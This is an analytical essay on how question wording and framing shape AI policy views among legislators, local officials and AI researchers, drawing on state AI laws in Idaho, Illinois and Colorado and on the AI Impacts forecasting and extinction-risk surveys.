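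Legislators seem to find approving words as hard to reject as voters do. In the survey, 96% supported the "careful management" of AI, which is unsurprising because few people would favor careless management. Legislators also chose between two views. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are "tremendous" and that any social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address". The second was that these risks are "a major concern" and that innovators need to consider them more seriously. The second view won 73% support, including 70% of Republicans. But legislators could choose it and still strongly support innovation, whereas choosing the first meant dismissing the risks. More balanced options might have divided the parties more.

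Democrats and Republicans disagreed over how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred less formal oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI.

Jacobson and colleagues examined votes, speeches and testimony on laws passed in three states between 2019 and 2022. The debates suggest that how the problem is described also matters.

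| Law | Main problem in the debate | What the law did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Opened documents about the software to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews video interviews for jobs | Transparency and privacy | Required notice and the applicant's consent | Bipartisan |
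| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Racial bias | Required some employers to report applicants' race | A small block of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Required insurers to test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Paused new purchases by police and public schools | Some Republicans in favour |

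Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a problem. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and argued that the existing bail system, which the software would help replace, was already unfair. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then changed his argument, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The committee narrowly approved the bill. Legislators later removed the bias requirement, and nobody voted against the amended bill.

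The shift from "bias" to "transparency" may not explain why the bill gained votes, because its content changed along with the argument. A legislator who thought it impossible to certify that software is free of bias could vote against any law demanding it and gladly support public access to documents, without being influenced by the wording. The content also changed in Illinois, where the second law required more of employers than the first.

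Colorado is a better case for the importance of framing, because the stricter law there won more Republican votes. The insurance law required only self-testing and reporting, with no enforcement, and it passed on a party-line vote. The facial recognition law paused purchases outright, yet it split the Republicans, including some who had spoken against the insurance law a year earlier. The severity of the rules can't explain this difference, but framing isn't the only other possible explanation. The insurance law burdened private companies, while the facial recognition law applied to public bodies. Ten insurance associations also opposed or sought to weaken the insurance law, and no academics testified on it. Six academics supported the facial recognition law, and only two witnesses opposed it.

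The Idaho case also shows why someone might choose a particular frame. The American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, played a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and software that identifies low-risk defendants makes such releases easier. The coalition's director told the committee that transparency was "the heart and most important piece of this bill". The director may have been sincere, and public access to the documents may be a good idea whoever proposes it, but a frame that both parties could accept was also useful to the insurers.

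The study covered only bills that became law. If arguments about racial bias defeated similar bills elsewhere, the study would understate the effect of that frame.

Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for agreement between the parties is shrinking as lobbying becomes better organised and each party works out its position. The opportunity still existed in December 2026, when Jones (2026) described bipartisan interest in AI regulation in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, an announcement from a technology trade association.

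### Do legislators learn differently from voters?

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) found that legislators did about as well as a large sample of the public at knowing what proposals would cost or save the government, learning from expert research on the subject, and using that knowledge to judge the proposals. This weakens one reason to expect loaded words to affect legislators less, namely that they are unusually good at evaluating policy. Their beliefs about costs were inaccurate and biased, but seeing the research made those beliefs more accurate and brought their positions on the proposals closer to them.

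By the time they voted on actual bills, however, legislators did seem to rely on accurate beliefs. The study attributes this to the legislative process rather than to any special skill among legislators. Hearings, official cost estimates and months of argument give legislators information that survey respondents don't have.

The study suggests when loaded words would matter most, although it didn't examine such words or AI. A legislator deciding which of several hundred bills to read knows little about any of them and may rely on the title or a lobbyist's summary, while a committee member who has sat through three hearings has less reason to do so. If so, the 2021 emails reached legislators at about the point when framing is most likely to influence them, and their clicks are weak evidence of how they would have voted a year later.

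Local officials may be easier to influence because many of them feel unprepared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and 52% of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, which probably accounts for much of the rise. An 18-point change in about a year shows that many of these officials did not yet have firm opinions. It is evidence that events could change their views, but the survey did not vary its wording, so it did not test the effect of framing.

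### Every task or every job

The evidence of wording effects is much better for AI researchers, although it concerns their forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform humans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, 15% of those contacted. The survey gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions.

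Some researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second forecast should therefore be at most slightly later than the first.

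The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave each event a 50% chance of happening. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported them as waits of 45 and 122 years.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI has since advanced faster than many of the survey's forecasts implied, but that doesn't affect the comparison because both groups answered at the same time.

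Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they point out that the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgens, shop assistants and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often answered that last question with a job in computing or mathematics, their own line of work. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

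People who report such results can easily overlook small changes in a definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes the first question as being about AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording would make the gap far less puzzling, because machines should master most professions before all of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of researchers conducted in 2019, used another definition, which covered more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that because of such changes, much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own.

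#### Two ways to ask for the same forecast

A second comparison in the 2023 survey comes closer to a true equivalency frame. Half of the researchers estimated how likely a milestone was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the number of years until the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. A person with consistent beliefs should give the same curve of probability over time in both formats. But for machines that can do every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 34 years in the first format and 17 years in the second.

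The question format doubled these researchers' estimate, even though they work with probabilities for a living. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used the same two formats in 2024 to ask researchers and the public when AI would become conscious, and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.88).

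Later surveys have not settled the matter. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises a question that asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by 2030. A ready-made list could steer people towards the option called "moderate", but showing this would require giving some of the experts a different list.

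### Losing control, and the meaning of "safety"

"Task" and "occupation" are hardly emotive words. Grace and colleagues' questions about human extinction are closer to the language of political argument, and each researcher received one of three versions.

| Possible cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Average probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
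| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also cause it using AI that works as they intend. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances overall, yet the researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. The averages differ by 3.2 percentage points, a gap unlikely to occur by chance in groups of this size, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey.

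The most likely explanation is that "inability to control" describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine and so perhaps to believe. The phrase may also arouse more fear, but the survey can't separate the two effects. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, so campaigners on either side could choose the figure that suits them and attribute this view to "most AI researchers" or "a minority".

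The public may be even more sensitive than AI researchers to how such questions are asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. Nobody gave AI researchers those examples, so it is unclear how much less their estimates would have shifted.

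One change of wording, which added a loaded word, made no difference to the researchers' answers. The survey asked how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", which it defined as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI. The definition gave four examples, such as research on existential risks. Some respondents saw a fifth example, identifying and reducing bias in AI models "to ensure fair and ethical decision-making".

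This extends "safety" to a subject that the British government later excluded from the work of its renamed institute, and that divided legislators in Illinois. A researcher who thinks that work on bias distracts from catastrophic risks, or the reverse, had a reason to answer differently. But the two groups gave almost identical answers (p = 0.56). With 1,329 respondents, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, so any effect was likely small. In the combined sample, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

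This result is weak evidence that experts look past labels. Researchers could easily have skimmed over one example in a list of five, and both versions used the word "safety", so the result doesn't show how they would have responded to a different word. They were also judging research, which many of them do for a living, rather than a law that might restrict it.

### Safeguards for a conscious AI

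Only one of these surveys gave AI researchers and the public the same experiment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked respondents to imagine that, ten years from now, they worked at a technology company and came to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. One group learned nothing more. A second learned that there were no safeguards or norms to reduce the chance of the model having painful experiences, and a third learned that there were safeguards. All three groups then said whether they supported the project.

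| What people learned | Researchers in support | Public in support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 54% | 42% |
| There are no safeguards | 22% | 21% |
| There are safeguards | 56% | 48% |

Researchers turned against the project without safeguards at least as sharply as the public did. They were more favourable than the public before hearing about safeguards, but the two groups were almost equally opposed after learning there were none.

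A project with safeguards is different from one without them, and a person who cares whether an AI suffers ought to distinguish between the two, so this result doesn't mean that a word swayed the experts. Mentioning safeguards seems to have little effect by itself. Support was only 2 points higher among researchers who were told the project had safeguards than among those who were told nothing about them, and the study found no significant difference between these two conditions across the whole sample. The people who were told nothing may have assumed that a large company would have safeguards anyway.

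The survey also included questions about regulation, but everyone saw the same wording. Two-thirds of the public agreed that governments should now regulate AI with subjective experience, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. More people in both groups agreed that developers should implement safeguards now (85% of the public and 68% of researchers). Researchers may have preferred the word "safeguards" to "regulation", but the two statements also differ in who would act, and someone who trusts companies more than governments could favour the safeguards statement for that reason alone.

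### Testing whether knowledge protects

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the loaded words in a description of an AI bill and asked legislators or AI researchers to judge it. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the stated purpose of AI rules, but their participants were members of the public. The emails to legislators measured interest, the AI Impacts surveys measured forecasts, and the safeguards experiment changed the facts participants were given.

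Finding enough participants would be hard. If the 129 legislative offices that answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey had been split between two descriptions of a bill, and about half had supported it, the wording would have had to shift support by about 25 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With as many AI researchers as Grace and colleagues recruited, a shift of about 5 points would be enough. When a group is as evenly divided as researchers were over regulating conscious AI, a 5-point shift can change whether a headline reports that experts are for or against regulation.

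Running the same experiment on experts and the public would still not show that knowledge protected the experts. AI researchers also differ from the public in age, income and nationality, and many earn their living from the technology that a bill would regulate. A researcher may ignore the word "chokehold" because they understand the test, or because they had already decided to oppose it.

A better experiment would vary what participants know as well as the words they read. Before participants read that a bill is a "safeguard" or a "chokehold", some legislators would receive a short technical briefing on how developers test AI models and how long testing takes. Some AI researchers would receive a plain briefing on what the agency could do, when it would have to decide and how a company could appeal. The other participants would receive no briefing. If the loaded words influenced the briefed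 participants less, their added knowledge would explain the difference, and comparing the effects of the two briefings would show which kind of knowledge each group had lacked.
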